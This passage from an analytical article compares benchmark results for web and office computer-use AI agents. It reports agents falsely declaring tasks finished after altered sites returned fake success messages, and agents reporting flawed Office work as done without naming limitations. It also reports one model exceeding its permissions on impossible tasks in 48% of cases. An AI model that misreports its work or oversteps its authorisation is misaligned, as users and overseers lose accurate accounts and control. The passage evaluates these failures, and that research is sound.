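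In each of the three families, the stronger model passed more tasks and made fewer false declarations. But except between GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the difference in false declarations was only three points. Even the best model was wrong more than half the time when it declared an altered task finished. *MIRAGE-Bench* also found only modest differences in hallucination rates between small and large models.

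Yin and colleagues label 75% of these agents' classified failures "belief failures", meaning that the agent declares the run finished although a required change is missing. One especially effective kind of alteration returned a success message without changing anything on the server, and 70% of those runs failed. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a copy of Amazon, received the false confirmation, and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It had passed the same task on the unaltered site.

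This agent may not have assumed anything without evidence, because it had received a confirmation. An agent that declares success after a click that visibly did nothing has no such evidence. BreakingWeb puts both in the same group, so the 75% is not a rate of unsupported assumptions.

The alterations that most resemble a missing element hide a control or block the obvious path. These alterations caused the agents to fail 34% of the tasks they had solved on the normal site, a smaller share than the average for all alterations. Yin and colleagues don't report whether the failing agents invented a replacement for the hidden control, gave up or clicked something else.

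Agents that worked from screenshots instead had mostly action failures, usually repeating the same action without progress. With screenshots alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 28.1% of tasks even on the normal sites.

### The newest models

That clumsiness with screenshots has largely disappeared, at least in familiar programs. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026) tested current models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, giving them screenshots but no page text. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Five models, including Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

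This is good evidence that these models rarely do lasting damage with a wrong click in Office, but weaker evidence that they act only on what they have seen. The grader checks the saved file, so a click on a button that isn't there doesn't lower the score if the agent recovers. Excel is also so well known that a model that assumes where a menu is will usually be right, and it gets the same score as one that reads the screen.

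Most of the remaining errors came from misread values, which caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation.

That 87% may have a different cause from BreakingWeb's belief failures, though the two look much alike. An agent that misreads 16 as 18 and types 18 did look at the evidence. It has no reason to warn the user, and it may misread the number again if it checks its work. Retrying didn't help much either. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improved vision, which should reduce such misreadings but wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from reporting a result it never looked at.

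OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This difference suggests that language models don't inevitably respond badly to impossible tasks. But the test measured whether the model stayed within its authorised target, and an agent can do that and still try to click a button that doesn't exist.

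Direct counts of invented elements, such as the 32.6% in the case study, come from small or older models. OSWorld, Online-Mind2Web and the Office test score task outcomes, so their results for newer models can't be compared with that figure. The newer models are clearly much better at finishing tasks and probably invent fewer elements too, but these tests don't measure how many fewer.
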